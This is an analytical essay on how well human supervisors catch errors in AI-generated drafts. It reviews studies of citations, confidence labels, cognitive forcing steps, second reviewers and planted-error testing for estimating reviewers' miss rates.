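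In City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, KPMG said that it expects staff to have a human validate content and verify sources. GPTZero suspects that nobody did so for this report, but KPMG was still looking into what had happened. If nobody did the check, the remedy is to make it unavoidable, but if someone did it and missed errors in most of the citations, the check itself needs to be better. EY withdrew a study with apparent AI errors in May 2026, and in August TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported similar problems in several PwC publications.

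Authors and peer reviewers both check academic papers, but their checks may not cover the references. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations in computer science papers, includes a survey with 94 usable responses from researchers. About four in ten said they copied reference entries without checking them, and about three-quarters of the peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. These answers suggest that peer review may not catch a fabricated reference. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, though people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

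### The missing denominator

These failures don't show how often review fails. The miss rate is the share of all errors that reviewers missed, so calculating it also requires the number they caught, and public cases show only some of the misses. Suppose each of 800 cases involving lawyers represents one error that a reviewer missed. The miss rate is 50% if reviewers elsewhere caught another 800 errors, but 1% if they caught 79,200. Some of the 800 cases may not belong in the calculation, because a brief that nobody checked isn't evidence of how well people check.

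A growing number of failures does not show that review is getting worse, either. If lawyers used AI for three times as many filings, the drafts had the same rate of errors, and reviewers missed half as large a share of those errors, the number of failures would still rise by 50%. Lawyers' use of AI is growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

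Even the count of missed errors is incomplete. An invented case is easy to prove because anyone can look it up and find nothing. Hicks describes other mistakes that look like ordinary legal writing, such as conceding a point the client didn't need to give up, and few of these will reach a database. Opposing lawyers also have a reason to look for false citations in court filings, and they found Sullivan & Cromwell's within days. A patient or an advice client has no opponent who checks the answer, so a hospital or charity could release many wrong drafts without a scandal. The absence of known failures at such a service is very weak evidence that its reviewers are catching errors.

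Records don't distinguish the serious errors that reviewers catch from minor edits. When a supervisor corrects a wrong limit on working hours, the system records an edited draft, just as it does when she fixes the grammar. If the software keeps only the final text, there is no record that she changed anything.

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem because they had the recording, every version of the note and people to compare them. The Davis pilot came close. Its physicians listed the errors in 356 drafts, and someone could look for those errors in the signed notes. But that check would overstate how well the physicians catch errors, because they had already noticed every error on the list. To find the ones they overlooked, someone else would have to compare the draft with what was said in the visit, then check which errors remained in the signed note.

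## Whether citations and confidence signals help the reviewer

A supervisor with a queue of drafts cannot check every one thoroughly, so many systems use citations and confidence labels to show her where to look. Developers assume that when a cited page does not support a claim, or a confidence label is red, she will slow down and find the error.

The rival hypothesis is that the reviewer relies on the signal instead of checking the draft. A draft about Rent Support, the invented benefit, looks well researched if it has five links, and she may approve it faster than the same text with none. Both hypotheses can be true, since she may catch more errors in drafts with a bad signal and fewer in drafts with a good one. The effect on released errors then depends on how many wrong drafts carry a good signal. An experiment can settle this only if it reports how people handle wrong answers separately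 from right ones, and many experiments measure only trust.

### Whether people open the links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a GPT-4 chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five per answer. Part of the cited group got links that the software had found for other participants' questions. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points after adjustment for age, politics and other traits, while these random links raised it by about 0.13. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

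The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants had to hover over one to see the address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Anyone who didn't look could not know that the links were random, so most of the gap between relevant and random citations is probably due to chance differences between the groups. When participants did look at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations. Checking therefore seems to have cancelled the effect of a random citation on trust, but participants seldom checked. Finding a random link did not lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

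Other studies of the public had similar results. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment with a representative US sample, found that links and citations raised trust even when they were incorrect or invented. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT's users checked references the most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was high even for chatbots with less accurate references.

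These people had little to lose from a wrong answer. A supervisor is accountable for the drafts she approves, so she would presumably open more links. But she also reviews far more drafts, with less time for each.

Other studies have found that citations help people judge answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), summarising this work, adds that people judged answers better when they verified the sources, though some over-reliance remained. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open the steps of a data analysis in a small window beside the claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. When the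 chatbot showed its computer code instead, people were less suspicious of the incorrect claims, presumably because code is harder to read.

The studies conflict less than they appear to. A citation can expose an error if it shows the evidence in a readable form, but if nobody opens it, it can only make the draft seem more authoritative. A study of physicians shows that reviewers can go wrong even when they read the cited passages, so it may not be enough for offices to get reviewers to open more links.

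### When physicians rated every citation

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. They could not skip the citations, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage.

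Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted CORA's right answers in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own right answers in 64.6% of the cases where CORA was wrong (the two reliance rates defined earlier).

Both rates changed sharply with the physicians' opinion of the citations:

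| First answers | Physician saw support in at least one citation | Physician saw support in none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Changed to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | Changed to the right answer in 17 of 50 cases (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) | Kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) |

When CORA was wrong and its citations did not seem to support its answer, physicians almost always kept their own correct answers. When the citations did seem to support it, physicians gave up their correct answers in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to passages that concern the right disease or drug but lack the evidence that would make the answer correct. The physicians had read the passages and still reached the wrong conclusion, so the signal did not replace checking in the way the rival hypothesis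 describes.

Each physician still had good reason to trust a citation that looked supportive, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the table's first column. It was also right in 50 of the 75 in the second column, so physicians would have gained on average by deferring even when no citation convinced them. CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the 736 cases, a higher rate than the physicians achieved with its help.

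According to the published counts, CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 of the 736 cases. The physicians were wrong in 44 of those (48%) on their own and in 61 after seeing CORA's answer, an estimated miss rate of 66%. Biro and colleagues found almost the same miss rate among physicians who edited drafts without citations, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. The physicians in the CORA study missed most of the system's errors even though they had to consider every source.

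### What the CORA study can and cannot prove

Chance alone would not easily explain the difference between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%. But the groups are small, and if three decisions among the 23 had gone the other way, the 35% would have been 22% or 48%.

The bigger problem is that the physicians sorted the cases into groups themselves. They rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already believed the answer may have rated its sources generously. In that case, her change of mind led to the rating, without any effect from the citation. More plausible wrong answers would also tend to come with better-looking passages, and would persuade more physicians even without them. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the same answers without citations, so they cannot say how many of the 15 physicians would have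 switched anyway.

They propose an experiment to separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign each right or wrong answer a passage that supports it, a passage that only matches its topic, a passage that contradicts it, or no passage. If physicians accepted more wrong answers with passages that only matched the topic than with no passage, the citations would be the cause.

The results also apply only to questions that passed an automatic filter. Before it answers, CORA uses a model to check whether the retrieved passages contain enough evidence, and it searches up to three times. It found sufficient evidence for 2,207 of 4,855 multiple-choice questions (45.5%) and for 437 of 998 open questions based on recent case reports (43.8%). The physicians saw only questions from the set of 2,207. An office that declined every question without sufficient evidence would answer fewer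 than half, and about one in eight of the answers the physicians saw was still wrong. This version of CORA used Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers. With GPT-5, CORA got 93.0% of the 2,207 questions right. A stronger model would therefore have given the physicians fewer wrong answers, but they might not have caught a larger share of the wrong ones.

### The full document, three passages or an explanation

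Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, compared three ways of presenting the evidence. They divided 162 members of the American public into three groups of 54. Each participant judged 15 AI-generated answers about three news articles on endangered animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it recommended, and on average 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

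The last two columns of this table come from the published averages. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers people accepted equals (acceptance − accuracy + 30%) ÷ 60%.

| Evidence | Time per answer | Accuracy | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
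| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. People with explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with passages, though they seldom rejected a right one.

Overall accuracy would be misleading in an office where only 5% of drafts are wrong. At the rates in the table, people would judge 95% of drafts correctly with explanations, 90% with full articles and 84% with passages. But of the 50 wrong drafts in every 1,000, they would approve about 30 with explanations, 13 with full articles and 10 with passages. With passages, they would also reject about 150 of the 950 correct drafts, compared with about 18 with explanations. A supervisor could recover many of these wrongly rejected drafts by opening the full page.

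Irons and colleagues attribute the result to what each tool automates. The passages save people a search but leave the decision to them. The explanation gives a verdict, and people who accept it no longer need to compare the answer with the article. People trusted the passages and the explanations about equally, but those who saw explanations trusted the AI that had written the answers more. They rated their trust in it at 5.4 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for people who saw passages and 4.1 for people who saw full articles.

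The instructions probably made this contrast stronger. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct. But the prompt told the model to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong, although the model sometimes objected. Participants therefore mistook a defense of the answer for an independent check. A model told to look for faults might have done better. An office should not present a paragraph on why the draft is right as a check on the draft.

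The search program may also have helped the passages group, because it looked for paragraphs that resembled the answer. When an answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, no paragraph could match it well, and the mismatch was easy to see. An answer that left out an exception would have matched its paragraphs, leaving no mismatch to notice.

The experiment partly supports this. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups on short answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people given explanations were significantly less accurate than people given the full article. People given passages also scored lower than those given the article, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Advice drafts are more like the summaries. The researchers also excluded data from people who had not opened the evidence, so the error rates describe only reviewers who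 open it.

### Explanations for radiologists

An explanation can help more when the reader has the expertise to test it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the other two formats were smaller and could be due to chance.

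Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find its mistakes. The comparison with seeing the diagnosis alone gives little support for this conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it. GPT-4 was also more accurate when prompted for step-by-step reasoning (80%) than for the diagnosis alone (75%). In cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this restriction removes the cases where AI help mattered most, and that the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained in a statistical model that accounted for GPT-4's errors.

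The clearest finding is that radiologists shown a ranked list still chose its top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when that diagnosis was wrong. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to keep their minds open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage the reader from thinking of a sixth. Similarly, a draft that lists four exceptions to a benefit rule could discourage a supervisor from thinking of a fifth.

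### Coloured signals

A coloured label takes less effort to read than a passage. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 26 writers, journalists and film-makers develop story ideas with an AI system that quoted from research documents. In one version, software compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one.

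Participants hovered over citations about 21 times per session with the colours, compared with 3.5 times without them. These figures overstate the change, because the underlines gave participants more to hover over, and they hovered over the ordinary citation numbers less than before. They opened source documents 2.6 times instead of 1.8, which could be chance. The colours did direct attention to poorly matched quotations. Among participants who used both kinds of marker, each poorly matched quotation drew about 3.2 hovers, compared with 0.9 for each well-matched one. The warnings were also accurate, as 79 of the 84 quotations in yellow or red were faulty.

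In Xu and colleagues' study, trust in the system rose with the colours, from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7, but a green underline shows only that the words appear in the source. One participant objected that the answers about hydrogen were misleading and factually wrong. The researchers did not review the 1,256 green quotations or measure whether people caught errors.

The best test of a confidence label is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a confidence rating with a traffic light. Blinded reviewers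 scored the second group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in those cases. The trial cannot show which cue produced the benefit. The accuracy figure might have made the physicians more careful with every case, or the traffic light might have drawn their attention to the cases with errors.

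According to the trial's registration, the light's colour depends on the average confidence that three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, assign to the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. GPT-5.1 is rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and may make the same errors. The planted errors probably understate this problem, because a model can more easily detect an error that someone else inserted than one it would make itself.

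### When the light is green and the draft is wrong

The trial's abstract gives one overall score and no result for wrong advice under a green light. The registration includes a planned analysis by colour, but wrong advice under a green light may have been very rare. If all three planted errors got red or orange lights, the trial contains no evidence on the effect of such advice.

The answer decides whether a traffic light is worth having. Suppose a supervisor without one misses 50% of wrong drafts. With the light, she misses only 20% of the wrong drafts that it marks red or orange, but 90% of those that it marks green. If the light catches 80% of wrong drafts, her overall miss rate is

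0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 90% = 34%

If the light catches only 40% of the wrong drafts, the reviewer misses 62% of them, and the office would do better without it. At these rates, the light helps only if it catches more than about 57%. The 90% is a guess, but the CORA study gives some reason to expect a high number, since physicians gave up right answers in about two-thirds of the cases where wrong advice came with a reassuring citation.

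Refusing at low confidence makes this worse, because the wrong drafts that still get through tend to be ones that would get a green light. If the light uses the same confidence score as the filter, the supervisor can learn little from it about those drafts.

### Uncertainty in words

An AI draft can also include wording that signals uncertainty. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered participants' trust in a system and made their answers more accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) lists uncertain language among the cues that change how much people rely on AI.

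In *Human Trust in AI Search*, highlighting the system's confidence in its conclusions made people less willing to trust and share them, whether that confidence was high or low. A supervisor who reacted this way would be slower and more cautious with every draft but have no better idea which ones to check.

In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, most wrong answers contained no hedges, which limits how well hedges can guide the reviewer. She might also take an unhedged statement as a sign of confidence, as she would from a colleague, and check it less.

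### One citation that misleads two checks

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that the safeguards do not fail on the same cases. Citations put this premise at risk because the automatic checker and the reviewer often judge a draft by the same passage. If that passage is on the right subject but does not establish the claim, both can wrongly accept it. The citation checkers that Verma tested often accepted such passages, and Chanda and colleagues believe that the physicians were also misled by them.

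Suppose 100 of an office's 1,000 drafts are wrong. In 70 of them, the cited page plainly does not support the claim. In the other 30, the citation is misleading. For example, a draft says that a client can work 16 hours a week and keep her full Rent Support, but the cited page says only that people who work up to 16 hours can *claim* Rent Support, not how much they receive. The checker and the supervisor both see the right benefit and the right number of hours on the page, so both may miss the error.

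This example assumes that the checker misses 10% of the plain errors and 60% of the misleading ones, while the supervisor misses 10% and 70%. It also assumes that their mistakes are independent within each group.

| Citation in the wrong draft | Wrong drafts | Passed by the checker | Then approved by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly bad | 70 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Misleading | 30 | 18 | 12.6 |
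| Total | 100 | 25 | 13.3 |

If the office tested each safeguard separately on all 100 wrong drafts, the checker would pass 25% and the supervisor would miss 28%. Multiplying the two gives 7%, so the office would expect to release 7 wrong drafts. But when the safeguards are used together, the supervisor approves more than half of the 25 wrong drafts that reach her, so the office would release about 13, nearly all with misleading citations.

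This calculation assumes that the supervisor does not know the checker's results. If the software puts a green tick beside every citation that passes, she may miss 30% of the plain errors and 90% of the misleading ones. About 18 wrong drafts would then be released, including five with errors that she could have caught without the ticks. The checker would still be worth having, because she would release 28 wrong drafts without it.

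The CORA study comes closest to a real example of safeguards used in sequence. Every question the physicians saw had already passed the automatic test of evidence, but they still ended with a wrong answer in two-thirds of the cases where CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues did not show physicians the questions that failed the test, so nobody can calculate how much the two safeguards' failures overlap.

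No study has yet measured this overlap for drafts in ordinary use, but the fourth premise is not a safe assumption when the checker, the confidence score and the reviewer all depend on the same retrieved passages. A reviewer who reads only the highlighted passage largely repeats the checker's work.

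## What a reviewer needs for approval to work as a check

A reviewer adds protection only if she can find errors that the citation check and the confidence filter miss. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, this depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. A supervisor who approves drafts needs the competence to judge the answer, access to the sources and the client's record, enough time, the authority to reject the draft, and some independence from it.

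### Failures that a written policy would not reveal

An office can promise all five conditions on paper and lack any of them in practice:

| Condition | Hidden failure | What the office could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The supervisor is an expert on housing, and the draft is about disability benefits. | How many planted errors she finds without help from software |
| Sources and record | She can open the cited guide but not the client's file, so she can't know that the client receives a disability supplement. | How often the review screen lacked something she needed |
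| Time | The policy tells her to open every link, but she has two hours for 60 drafts. | Her usual review time against the time a competent check takes |
| Authority | She may reject any draft, but each rejection returns to her own queue and counts against her target. | Her rejection rate against the measured error rate |
| Independence | She reads the draft before thinking about the question, so she considers only the exceptions it mentions. | How often she recorded her own answer first, and how often it differed from the draft |

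Most of these measures come from Ghanem, who argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. But overriding the machine doesn't prove that an operator is reviewing. If 5% of drafts are wrong and a supervisor rejects 5%, she may be rejecting correct drafts and approving the ones with errors.

Authority is the hardest condition for an outsider to observe. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists organisational protection among the things reviewers need. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), written by the UK government team behind an AI writing assistant, gives an invented example. Sarah's employer requires hiring managers to check an AI tool's scores before they shortlist candidates. She reads the scores and the reasons, finds them plausible and changes nothing, because she assumes her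 employer wouldn't provide an unreliable tool. The second assessment follows the policy but has become a formality.

A capable reviewer can also run the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault, so they were confident while missing defects that gave no outward sign. A supervisor makes a similar mistake if she confirms that every link opens and every figure matches but never asks which clients the rule excludes.

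### Answering before reading the draft

One way to make a reviewer more independent is to have her answer the question before she reads the AI's draft. Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it, depending on the design.

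These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove. The last row is a calculation from the published averages, so it is approximate:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

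The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve, and the last row suggests this is because people also made less use of correct suggestions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same drawback in its account of the experiment.

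This trade-off depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only 5% of 1,000 suggestions were wrong, forced thinking would add about 10 right choices where the AI erred and lose about 48 where it was right. The loss may be partly chance, since it is calculated from a five-point difference between rounded figures. It would also be smaller for a supervisor because, unlike the participants, she can look up the cited page when she disagrees with a draft.

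The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. That result depends on the measure, because both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove.

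Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

In an advice office, writing a full answer first would use up most of the time that the draft saves. The supervisor could instead spend perhaps a minute writing one line with the answer she expects and any exceptions that might apply, and then open the draft. If the draft left out an exception, she would have something to compare it with, which a link can't provide. None of these experiments tested a first answer this short. An office could try it on one draft in ten, which would add an average of six seconds per draft and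 also provide the before-and-after answers needed to calculate reliance rates.

### Confirming each cited passage

Software can hold a draft until the supervisor has opened every cited passage and marked whether it supports the claim. The physicians who tested CORA had to do this and still missed most of its errors, though the step may have helped somewhat.

Approval is more likely to work as a check if the reviewer can easily verify the draft's claims. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A short source passage beside the claim takes less effort to check than a link to a 40-page guide. If each passage takes 20 seconds to check, a draft with five citations would take about 100 seconds longer to review.

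Short passages can also make reviewers reject more correct drafts, as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The supervisor should therefore be able to open the whole page before she rejects a claim. If confirming a passage takes one click, she may soon click without reading. Having her highlight the words that establish the claim would make this harder but take longer.

### A second reviewer

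If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and a reviewer misses 60% of them, she releases 30 wrong drafts. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate lowers this to 18 if their misses are independent, but leaves it at 30 if they miss the same errors. The second review also nearly doubles reviewing time. If each reviewer also rejects 5% of the 950 correct drafts and either can block release, the number of correct drafts blocked rises from about 48 to about 93.

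A second reviewer is worth adding only if she works without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Ideally she doesn't see the draft either, since the oncologists' answers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues became much more alike once they edited the same text. She can answer the question from the sources, and someone can then compare her answer with the approved draft.

Two people can also each assume the other has done the checking. Reason reprints much of *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a July 2026 California appeals court decision. A lawyer had used AI to add quotations to a brief during recesses in another trial. He said he had asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so. The brief went to the court with fictitious quotations that neither had checked.

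### More review for higher stakes

An office with limited review time can spend more of it on the drafts that could do the most harm. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the UK public sector's testing framework, recommends more rigorous tests as the possible impact grows, and the same idea applies to review. A supervisor who spends four minutes on each of 100 drafts needs 400 minutes. In the same time, she could spend 12 minutes on each of 20 high-stakes drafts and two minutes on each of the other 80. She would probably miss more errors in the 80, so the office has to identify the high-stakes drafts correctly.

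The question often shows the stakes, for example if a client faces eviction or a deadline tomorrow. Selecting drafts for review by the model's confidence is riskier than selecting them by stakes. In *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions put to the UK's prime minister into 21 topics. Eight versions of the set-up, with small changes to the instructions or the form of the answer, were all between 68% and 70% accurate. But a rule that sent every output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have sent 0.9% of outputs under one version and 41.0% under another.

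In the default version, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and the rest were 83.6% accurate, so it picked out many of the errors. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged 0.9%, and the rest were hardly more accurate than the full set. Almost every score was then close to 1, possibly because the software read the score before the model had given its final answer. Yorke did not test reviewers, but her results show that an office could improve its prompt, see no change in accuracy, and lose nearly all of its human review without anyone deciding to remove it.

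Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Looking up cited cases

Software can check much faster than a person whether a cited court case exists. Hicks describes a free service from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. Developers can use it to check a whole brief at once. The check takes little of a lawyer's time, except when a genuine case is missing from the database and the lawyer has to look it up.

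The lookup can't detect a real case cited for something it doesn't establish, or one that a later court has set aside. The lawyer has to read the case to find the first problem and use a citator, a service that tracks later decisions, to find the second. Hicks adds that AI-written briefs sometimes drop strong arguments from the client's earlier filings, which only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice. The lookup is most useful if the lawyer spends the time it saves on reading.

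### Measuring the miss rate with planted errors

An office can estimate its miss rate by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many of those drafts its supervisors approve. If a supervisor edits a draft, the error should count as caught only if it is gone from the edited version.

A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If the true miss rate is *m*, the probability of catching all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which this probability falls to 5%:

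*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If reviewers catch all 30 planted errors, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is 9.5%, so they may still miss about one error in ten. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 60 errors without a miss, and 1% takes about 300. If they miss 6 of 30, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 39%. Thirty errors divided among ten supervisors give a rough miss rate for the team, but with only three errors each, a reader can learn very little about any one supervisor.

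The best source of planted errors is the office's own wrong drafts, particularly those that passed the citation check and the confidence filter. The office should run any invented errors through the same filters and discard those that are caught. The planted errors should also match the real mix of error types, because supervisors may miss some types more often than others. If supervisors miss 20% of wrong figures and 70% of missing exceptions, a test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 45%. If real errors are 80% missing exceptions and 20% wrong figures, the true rate is 60%.

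Supervisors who expect a test may open more links than usual. To limit this, the office can tell them that tests take place, but not when. This is fairer than secrecy and probably changes their behaviour less than announcing a test week. The office can also plant errors sparingly. If supervisors review 100 drafts a day and two are wrong, planting one error a day raises the daily number of errors from two to three and gives the office 30 planted errors in 30 working days. To see whether behaviour has changed, the office can compare how many links supervisors open during the test with how many they opened before. Some extra care may be welcome, and Ghanem recommends planted faults partly to keep reviewers alert, but the measured rate then applies only while the planting continues.

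Planted drafts are safest when they answer old or invented questions, because no client is waiting for them. The software should give each one a mark that the supervisor can't see, and for these drafts the approve button should record her decision without sending anything. If the software can't confirm that a draft is genuine, it should hold the draft. As soon as she decides on a planted draft, the software should tell her about the planted error, so that she doesn't remember the wrong rule and repeat it. The office also has to keep planted drafts out of any collection that the system searches or learns from.

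The same test can measure under-reliance if it includes drafts that an expert has confirmed as correct. Without them, a supervisor could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Real errors provide a check on the planted-error result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording how serious each defect in AI-written work is and whether people find it during review, after review or once the work is in use. For example, supervisors might correct real errors in 30 drafts in a month and approve 1,000 others. If an expert regrades 200 of the approved drafts, chosen at random, and finds six wrong, that suggests about 30 are wrong in the full 1,000. Supervisors would then have caught 30 faulty drafts and missed about 30, a miss rate of about 50%. With only six errors found, the true rate could be between about 27% and 68%. A large gap between this rate and the planted-error result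 would suggest that the planted errors were unrealistic or that supervisors had changed how they worked.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. His argument against them has five steps:

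1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. The condition protects the public only if that person can recognise and correct the algorithm's errors.
3. Most evidence shows that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore makes faulty systems look acceptable without making them safe.
5. When harm follows, the blame falls on the overseer, who had little control over the system.

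For the third step, Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and instructions to verify. People who override algorithms often make matters worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Green also points to the basic difficulty of asking government staff to catch the mistakes of an algorithm that was adopted because it predicts better than they do.

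His example for the fourth step is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court doubted the software's accuracy and fairness but let judges use it in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. His example for the fifth is the arrest of a man in Detroit after a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

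Green's cases are mostly predictions, which nobody can check at the time. A supervisor can look up a benefit rule, so the third step is weaker for drafts with good sources. But present evidence suggests it is not much weaker, because the physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed two-thirds of the errors in their drafts.

One reply is that someone must remain answerable, because a client who receives bad advice needs a person who can explain it and put it right, which software can't do. But that person need not be the supervisor, since the managers who chose the tool and set her workload could answer for the errors she had no time to find. Making someone answerable also does little to reduce errors unless that person can change how the office works.

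Another reply is that imperfect review still removes errors. A supervisor who catches a third of 50 wrong drafts spares about 17 clients a wrong answer. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. But this argument holds only if the office would have used the same system without a reviewer. If the office would have insisted on an error rate of 2% but accepts 5% because a supervisor checks the drafts, it releases about 33 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 20. A supervisor who misses two-thirds of errors can offset an error rate at most one and a half times as high, which here is 3%.

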